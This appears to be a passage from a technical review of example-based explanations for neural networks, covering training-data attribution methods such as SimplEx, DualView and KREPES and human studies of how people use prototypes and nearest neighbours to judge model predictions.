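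The same pattern appears when networks are trained without labels. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) compared two kinds of score for training examples. Loss-based scores estimate how deleting an example would change the network's training loss on the input, counting only changes to the part of the network that produces the embedding. Representation-based scores, which include the weights from SimplEx, use only the embeddings. On handwritten digits and heartbeat recordings, every method's highest-ranked examples shared the input's label more often than its lowest-ranked ones. Representation-based scores usually did best, as expected, because the test favors examples that resemble the input.

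Because the loss in contrastive learning depends on pairs of inputs, Crabbé and van der Schaar found no obvious way to define a loss-based score for it. They therefore tested their contrastive network only with representation-based scores.

The paper also compares networks trained on the same digits for different tasks: reconstructing images, removing noise, filling in missing parts, and classifying. The example scores from any two networks had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.12. If each network gave equal weight to a few neighbours, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that two networks shared about one neighbour in ten. The task therefore seems to affect which examples count as similar. However, two networks trained on the same task from different random starts might also have weakly correlated scores, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

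### Tests with a planted cause

Planting a cause in the training data and checking whether the method finds it takes less compute than repeated retraining. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) uses this test alongside the two label tests. It adds the same mark to some training images of one class, trains a network, and then adds the mark to test images from the other classes. If the network assigns one of these test images to the marked class, the mark is the likely reason, so the top-ranked training example should be a marked one. A random ranking would pass 3% of the time.

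Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed the labels of those images to one target class. The trained network then assigned other images with the square to that class. The researchers flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had been altered. When they measured similarity with kernels based on the network's gradients, they caught almost every altered test image with almost no false alarms.

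Inner products in the last hidden layer did much worse. Engel and colleagues report a precision of 1.65% and a recall of 50.6%, but these can't both be right. Finding half of 10,000 altered images at that precision would mean flagging about 300,000 images, and the two test sets contain 20,000. Engel and colleagues plausibly suggest that the layer might do poorly in general because a classifier has removed most of the differences within a class by that point. Altered and genuine members of the target class would then look alike, and so would the sub-groups that a reader might want to tell apart.

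Even with planted causes, a method could pass the test by finding similar images rather than influential ones, because the altered test and training images share a visible square. Raw pixel distance would be a useful baseline. If it also found the altered training images, passing the test would be weak evidence that a method measures influence.

### Replacing a network with its gradient kernel

The empirical neural tangent kernel, used in the best of these methods, measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the network's gradients:

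k(x, x') = ⟨∂f(x)/∂θ, ∂f(x')/∂θ⟩

Here θ stands for all the network's parameters and f for one of its outputs. If a small gradient step raises the output on x', the output on x changes in proportion to k(x, x'). It rises if k(x, x') is positive and falls if k(x, x') is negative. The kernel therefore comes closer than distance to measuring influence, but only for a small step from the current parameters.

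Engel and colleagues fitted a linear model on top of this kernel to imitate a trained classifier. To test it, they ranked the test inputs by the probability each model assigned to the correct class, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across eight combinations of network and data, τ was between 0.70 and 0.88. A τ of 0.78 means that the two models rank 89% of pairs in the same order.

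Matching the network's accuracy is a much weaker check. For one image classifier, linear models based on six different kernels all came within about half a percentage point of its accuracy, while τ ranged from 0.41 to 0.78.

Even a perfect imitation wouldn't settle which examples shaped the embedding, because different lists of weights can fit equally well, as they can when reconstructing a single embedding. Tsai and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the kernel matrix is singular, for example because the data contain duplicates.

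Engel and colleagues also found that no small set of training examples dominated the contributions in any case they examined. Most of the data contributed a little to each output, so they warn that showing only the top examples can mislead. For example, if 5,000 dog photographs contribute 0.001 each and the top five contribute an extra 0.02 each, the top five make up only about 2% of the total. Scaling all gradients to the same length may have spread the contributions out, since they were more concentrated without it.

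DualView produces short lists of training examples. Yolcu and colleagues replace the network's last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier in which only examples near or beyond the boundary between classes have non-zero weights. A setting controls how many examples do. The length of the list depends on the replacement model, so a short list isn't evidence that only a few examples shaped the original network.

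### KREPES: scoring landmarks without labels

KREPES, which Zarvandi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies gradient kernels to networks trained without labels. It starts by computing the kernel of the finished network and choosing a set of landmarks, usually 1,000 training examples. It then writes the embedding as

f(x) = Σ_l k(x_l, x) A_l + γ

where A_l is a list of coefficients for landmark l, one per embedding dimension, and γ is a constant shift.

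The initial coefficients A₀ come from the leading eigenvectors of the landmarks' kernel matrix, much as in kernel PCA without centring. They depend on how similar the landmarks are, but not on the objective that the network was trained to minimise. KREPES then takes a single step towards a lower value of that objective:

ΔA = −(H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(A₀)

The gradient ∇L gives the direction of steepest increase, and H approximates the curvature, which determines how far to move in each direction. The score of landmark l for input x is

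k(x_l, x) ‖ΔA_l‖

A landmark with similarity 0.9 and a coefficient change of 0.2 scores 0.18. Another with similarity 0.4 and a change of 0.6 scores 0.24, so it ranks higher despite being less similar.

Zarvandi and colleagues call high-scoring landmarks influential, but the score doesn't estimate the effect of deleting them. The gradient adds up the loss over the whole training set, so other examples near landmark l can change A_l a lot. Removing the landmark from a training set of a million examples, while keeping it in the formula, would hardly change its score. A high score seems to mark a region where the objective moved the embedding, and the landmark represents that region.

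The main evidence is again agreement with labels. The top landmark had the same label as the input 87.2% of the time on Adult, a census data set with two income groups, and 77.2% on Covertype, which has seven types of forest. The nearest landmark by cosine similarity in the network's embedding had the same label as the input 80.9% of the time on Adult and 55.0% on Covertype.

These gains are larger after correcting for how often a landmark would match if it always came from the most common class. That baseline is about 76% in the original Adult data, where the most common class is the lower income group, and 49% on Covertype. Applying the same correction as for weight purity gives 0.47 against 0.20 on Adult, if the version used here has the same split, and 0.55 against 0.12 on Covertype.

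However, KREPES uses a different similarity measure from the baseline and also multiplies it by the coefficient change. Ranking landmarks by k(x_l, x) alone would show which of the two changes helps. The baseline could also choose only among the landmarks, whereas a user looking for neighbours would normally search all the training data. One of the baseline's figures for Adult also looks wrong, because the chance that at least one of the nearest landmarks has the right label is 0.809 for both one and two landmarks but 0.968 for three.

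Zarvandi and colleagues ranked landmarks by the size of their coefficient changes and counted how many of the top landmarks were needed to include all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The counts for five training objectives were 12, 18, 26, 27 and 81. They interpret low counts as a sign that an embedding covers the classes well. The objectives with lower counts did have higher accuracy, though all five accuracies were within 1.5 points of each other.

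Drawing at random from ten equally common classes, it would take about 29 draws on average to see every class. A count of 12 or lower would occur less than 1% of the time, and one of 81 or higher about 0.2% of the time, so these two counts are probably not due to chance. The other three are ordinary for random draws, and none of the five shows that the landmarks influenced the embedding.

The deletion test comes closest to supporting a causal claim. Zarvandi and colleagues classified inputs by their 50 nearest neighbours in the original network's embedding, then deleted the ten highest-scoring landmarks. The classifier's confidence fell by about 0.05 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.0012 for ten random deletions. They conclude that KREPES identifies the examples that support the structure of the embedding.

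The network was not retrained after the landmarks were deleted, so the embeddings did not change. If each neighbour has one vote, a fall of 0.05 means that the correct class lost 2.5 votes out of 50, as we would expect if some of the deleted landmarks were close neighbours with the right label. Ten examples drawn at random from 1,000 would include only 0.5 of the 50 neighbours on average, so deleting them could hardly have had an effect. Deleting the ten nearest neighbours would be a fairer comparison, and retraining without the landmarks would test whether they influenced the embeddings.

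### Finding sub-groups that the embedding mixes

KREPES may be more useful for checking how an embedding treats sub-groups, which doesn't require a claim about causes. Zarvandi and colleagues applied it to FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with seven racial groups, and recorded the group of each photograph's top landmark. The top landmark came from the same group for 77% of the photographs of Black people, but for only 30% of those of Indian people. Another 23% of the photographs of Indian people had a top landmark from the Middle Eastern group, and 22% had one from the Latino group. A third of the photographs of Southeast Asian people had an East Asian top landmark.

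If the groups are about equally common among the landmarks, a random landmark would match about 14% of the time. The embedding therefore contains some information about every group mentioned here but separates some of them poorly. A user who names dimensions after sub-groups can use such a table to see which names are likely to mislead. For example, a dimension built from Middle Eastern faces might also respond to many Indian ones.

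The audit needs group labels, though training doesn't. Zarvandi and colleagues attribute the mixing to the training objective, but similar mixing could already exist in the kernel or the choice of landmarks. Repeating the table with plain nearest neighbours, and with the initial coefficients A₀, would help separate these explanations.

In a similar audit of Adult, the top landmarks matched a person's gender and family relationship more than their education or occupation. Part of this ranking may come from the measure, which scores agreement on a feature by dividing the difference by the feature's range and subtracting the result from one. Two random people score 0.5 on average for a feature with two equally common values, and 0.67 for one spread evenly over its range. The top landmarks have less room to improve on random ones for the second type of feature, so it can look less important.

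### Examples that push an input away

KREPES can give negative scores, which Zarvandi and colleagues interpret as repulsion. In one case, landmarks showing deer had strongly negative scores for a brown bird in tall grass. The researchers suggest that training had separated the deer and the bird despite their similar backgrounds. This is plausible because contrastive learning explicitly pushes the embeddings of different images apart.

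A negative score is weaker evidence than it appears. The length ‖ΔA_l‖ can't be negative, so the score's sign comes from the kernel. If k(x_l, x) is negative, landmark l's term in the formula moves the input in the direction opposite to the landmark's own movement. This can still bring the two closer together, as when the landmark starts at 0 on a line and moves right while the input starts at 10 and moves left. The score also ignores the direction of ΔA_l, so two landmarks whose terms cancel can both have high positive scores.

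Another KREPES score measures how far and which way a landmark's term moves the input along a chosen direction in the embedding, such as one that separates pictures of the sea from other pictures. By this score, landmarks showing cars tended to move images away from "sea", while some showing aeroplanes moved them towards it. Choosing the direction from the landmark to the input would directly test whether the landmark repels the input.

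Non-negative explanations can't express this, because no listed example can count against the input. SimplEx would describe the bird as a mixture of similar images, which might reproduce its embedding exactly. The deer could be missing from the list even if the embedding would have been quite different without them. The retraining test of Tsai and colleagues also doesn't work on non-negative lists as it stands, because it starts by removing examples with negative contributions.

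I-KDR has the same limitation, though it is less obvious. Its list of examples fully describes what a dimension responds to, but examples with zero weight can still have shaped it. For instance, the between-class term can shift weight away from the photographs of Anna that most resemble Ben. Photographs of Ben would then have influenced the "Anna" dimension without appearing in its list.

Retraining would show how often this happens, and it should be practical because I-KDR's data sets are small. One could remove a dimension's top examples as a group, refit the model from the same starting weights for the remaining examples, and measure how much the activations on test inputs change. As a control, one could remove the same number of similar examples that are not on the list. If that changed the dimension just as much, the list would still describe what the dimension responds to, but it wouldn't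 identify the examples that shaped it.

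## Human studies: what people learn from example-based explanations

Purity, reconstruction error and retraining tests do not require human participants. Studies with people have mostly used simpler explanations than I-KDR's weighted lists, such as an input's nearest neighbours, typical members of a class, or the images that most activate part of a network.

### Ten clinicians and one patient

Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians one explanation from SimplEx, which rebuilds a patient's embedding as a weighted average of other patients' embeddings. The model predicted that a patient called Joe would die of prostate cancer. The explanation gave 66% of the weight to Bill, who had died of it, and 34% to Max, who had survived. The clinicians then rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

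Nine agreed that knowing which features make two patients more or less alike is important. Six agreed that the weights matter, and five that equal weights would hide valuable information. Only four thought it important that clinicians can choose the comparison patients, which SimplEx was designed to let them do, and five disagreed. Six agreed that they would doubt the prediction for Joe if Bill had not died of his cancer.

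A sample of ten clinicians can detect a nearly unanimous opinion but little else. If the ten were a random sample, agreement by six would be compatible with 26% to 88% agreement among all clinicians, and agreement by nine with 56% to almost 100%. A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but the study also had no comparison group and no task with right or wrong answers, so it couldn't show whether clinicians who valued the weights could also judge the model's next prediction correctly.

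### Three uses of a list of examples

One dimension is built mostly from photographs of Anna lit from the left. A reader could use its examples to name the dimension, to predict its activation on a new photograph, or to notice that a face-recognition model has mislabelled a photograph. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. A reader who names the dimension "Anna" would predict its activation poorly on photographs of her in other light. A reader who already knows Anna and Ben can spot a wrong label without learning anything about the dimension.

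The names people give dimensions are hard to score because there are no known correct names to compare them with. Annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT's embedding about as often as for its real dimensions, so being able to name a dimension doesn't make the name correct. Other people could test a name by using it to predict activations, as language models do in automated checks, but none of the studies below did this.

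### Predicting activations

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) came closest to testing whether people can predict a dimension's value. The researchers studied feature maps, which are groups of units that detect one pattern across a whole image, and averaged each map's response into one number per image. Participants saw the images that activated a map most and least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly.

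The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with natural photographs as reference images, and 82% of the time with synthetic images generated to activate the map as strongly as possible. Without reference images, they were close to the chance level of 50%. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on such networks did no better than lay participants.

The task was deliberately easy, because one of the two new photographs came from the map's highest activations and the other from its lowest. A reader of an I-KDR dimension might face a harder task, such as telling an activation of 0.4 from one of 0.6. The study's reference images also differed from I-KDR's, since they were inputs that activate a map rather than examples that make up a dimension.

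Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked participants which of two square patches, placed over part of an image, would change a CNN unit's activation more. Synthetic feature visualizations gave participants no measurable advantage over simpler alternatives.

### Typical examples and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical examples, or prototypes, are rarely sufficient on their own. In Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's talk on the paper, they explain that people tend to over-generalise from them. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore adds criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, it computes

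f(x) = (1/n) Σ_i k(x_i, x) − (1/m) Σ_j k(z_j, x)

where x_1, …, x_n are all the examples and z_1, …, z_m are the prototypes. The first term is the average similarity of x to the data, and the second is its average similarity to the prototypes. The second term is also the activation of a dimension that gives each prototype equal weight. If x has an average similarity of 0.5 to the data but only 0.1 to the prototypes, f(x) is 0.4 and x is a good candidate. MMD-critic picks examples with a large positive or negative f(x) and favours a varied set.

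*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* includes a pilot study with four participants. For each question, they saw six related groups of animals, such as kinds of fox, and chose the group that a new photograph belonged to. Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces the results in slides on the paper. Participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with the same number of random images, and 56% with all the images. Adding criticisms increased the time per question from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes.

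Each participant answered 18 scored questions across the four conditions, so each condition received about 18 answers in total. The advantage of adding criticisms is therefore about two answers. One NIPS reviewer of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016) also objected that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much.

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) ran a similar task and collected 1,600 valid answers. Participants saw six images from each of six classes and assigned a new image to one of the classes. The researchers chose images with MMD-critic and with two methods that use the classifier itself. The first method relied on the classifier's confidence. The second used images that kept their label under repeated adversarial changes as prototypes, and images whose label changed after one step as criticisms.

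| Selection method | Six prototypes (% correct) | Three prototypes, three criticisms (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic | 53.2 | 50.6 |
| Classifier's confidence | 52.4 | 49.4 |
| Resistance to adversarial changes | 55.0 | 57.1 |

Accuracy with random images was 49.8%. In Stock and Cisse's results, adding criticisms lowered accuracy for two of the three methods, although they write that it always helps. With about 230 answers per condition, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. Even the best condition's 7-point lead over random images could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11), so the large gains in the pilot look unreliable. Both studies also tested how well people learned image categories, which is different from predicting what a model will do.

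### Detecting errors

Most of the larger studies ask people to judge whether a model is right. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) showed 320 lay participants an image, the model's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class.

On ImageNet, which covers a thousand everyday categories, participants who saw neighbours were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the confidence and 72.1% to 73.9% for those who saw heatmaps. On dog breeds, seeing neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. The gain is about 0.5 standard deviations of individual scores, and the loss is about 0.4.

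The dog results are worse than they look, because a participant who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time. Two-thirds of the test images had a wrong label, half of them because of adversarial changes. The neighbours of a mislabelled dog often showed a nearly identical breed, which lay participants could not tell from the right one. On ImageNet the difference was often obvious, as when a bee-eater labelled "lorikeet" appeared next to real lorikeets.

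When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often they occur in practice, participants shown neighbours were 82.9% accurate on dogs. A rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.5 was 81.1% accurate. But people shown neighbours or heatmaps for the predicted label tended to accept labels more often, which can raise accuracy without improving judgement because most labels are right in practice.

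*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) raises the same problem about earlier studies of incorrect explanations. Those studies measured the joint accuracy of people and AI, so the effects they found could reflect changes in trust or reliance instead of understanding. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that example-based explanations often make people rely more on predictions, even wrong ones.

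*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured this tendency directly in 19 studies with 50 participants each. The studies hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanations. Two of the four methods tested, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, explain a prediction by matching parts of the image to small patches of training images. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities to its patches, while ProtoTree uses them as yes-or-no steps in a decision tree. The other two, GradCAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. In one task, participants judged a single prediction. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. The table gives the results for photographs of birds.

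| Method | Correct predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | Right class picked out of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. With ProtoPNet, they accepted correct predictions more often than wrong ones by about 20 percentage points, the largest gap of any method, so its patches carried some useful information. The gap was only 3 points with ProtoTree. GradCAM did best when participants chose among four classes but hardly helped them judge a single prediction, so the ranking of methods depends on the task.

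The last column covers only images that the model classified correctly. The researchers also tested the heatmap methods on misclassified images, where GradCAM fell to 26.4%, about the chance level of 25%. They did not test the two prototype methods on misclassified images.

People's judgments of what looks similar also differed from the models' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' similarity ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. Readers of an I-KDR explanation may also not see the resemblance between an input and the examples that the kernel scores as similar.

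*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises an earlier evaluation of this type for using fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each option means. However, the four-way choice in HIVE does not depend on ratings, and its results also left much room for improvement.

Despite these results, HIVE's participants liked having explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 points more accurate, depending on the stakes. The clinicians' favourable ratings of SimplEx are therefore weak evidence that it would improve their decisions.

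More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had two groups of 25 people watch a simulated driving agent, one group with prototypes and the other with no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate the agent's failures but did not make them more confident overall. In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose which of two sets of generated prototypes better matched an image, and did better than chance on ImageNet. However, one set came from randomly selected classes, so participants may have needed only a rough resemblance to choose correctly.

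*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) explores replacing human participants with AI models that can read text and images. In one condition, the model acts as a participant and sees a prediction with the two nearest training examples and their true and predicted labels. This could make it cheap to compare many kinds of lists of examples, but the simulated answers would need checking against real readers' answers, particularly where people and models judge similarity differently.

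### Sparsity, locality and purity

These studies provide little evidence about the properties that I-KDR tries to give its dimensions. Borowski and colleagues varied the length of the list. With a single strongly activating photograph, participants predicted activations correctly 73% of the time, and they tended to do better with nine, or when they also saw weakly activating images. The shortest list is therefore not always the best, but very long ones have drawbacks too. In a study of 100 people described in the 2025 survey, larger explanations slowed responses and reduced satisfaction.

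*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) comes closest to testing locality. Ford and Keane asked 98 people who did not know the Kannada script to judge a model's labels for 36 handwritten digits; half the labels were wrong. One group saw the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class. The other saw three typical members of that class, which were farther from the input on average (6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the centre of the class (4.14 against 5.55).

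Participants judged 70% of the labels correctly with the typical examples and 65% with nearest neighbours, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. They were also faster with the typical examples, taking 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7, and were no less willing to accept correct labels. They rated the two kinds of explanation as equally helpful. Nearest neighbours probably led to more mistakes because those of a mislabelled digit are the members of the wrong class that most resemble it, which makes the error look reasonable.

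As printed, the formula that ranks the typical examples does not include the input, so it would select the same three digits for every input with the same predicted label. I-KDR's list for a dimension is also the same for every input. But the study does not test I-KDR's locality penalty, which measures how far the listed examples lie from each other, not from the input. The study also changed distance and typicality together, so it can't separate their effects.

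None of these studies varied purity. Nguyen and colleagues and Ford and Keane took every neighbour from the predicted class, so all their lists were pure. Such lists can hide a useful warning that the model is confused, as when six of the ten nearest neighbours of an image labelled "lorikeet" are bee-eaters but people see only the nearest lorikeets. A direct test for I-KDR would show people dimensions with different purities but similar list lengths and variances, then ask them to predict activations on new inputs.

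### When the examples share more than a class

Readers can misname a dimension even when its list of examples is perfectly pure. Suppose a dimension consists of ten photographs of aeroplanes against a blue sky, and the kernel mostly compares backgrounds. The weight purity is 1, and most readers would call the dimension "aeroplanes". But its activation might be 0.2 for an aeroplane in a hangar and 0.8 for a street lamp against a blue sky.

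Real data and models have such patterns. In the 2021 survey *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, MMD-critic's criticisms for aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 include many on white backgrounds, which draws attention to the sky behind the typical ones. Stock and Cisse found that an image classifier often labelled street lamps against a blue sky as traffic lights.

They also used criticisms to find a racial bias in the class "basketball". About 53% of the training images included a Black person and 55% a white person. The figures were 78% and 44% among the prototypes, and about 20% and 90% among the criticisms. All these images belong to the same class, so purity could not have revealed the difference. In a few pairs of similar photographs from the internet, the classifier recognised basketball when the players were Black and chose other labels when they were not.

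Two kinds of counterexample would help explain an I-KDR dimension: members of the named class with low activations, such as the aeroplane in the hangar, and members of other classes with high activations, such as the street lamp. Criticisms from only within the class would leave out the street lamp, which is the better clue that the dimension responds to the sky.

Zimmermann and colleagues' patch task could test whether such counterexamples work. Readers would predict whether covering the aeroplane or the sky lowers the activation more. Readers who had seen only the ten pure examples would probably choose the aeroplane.
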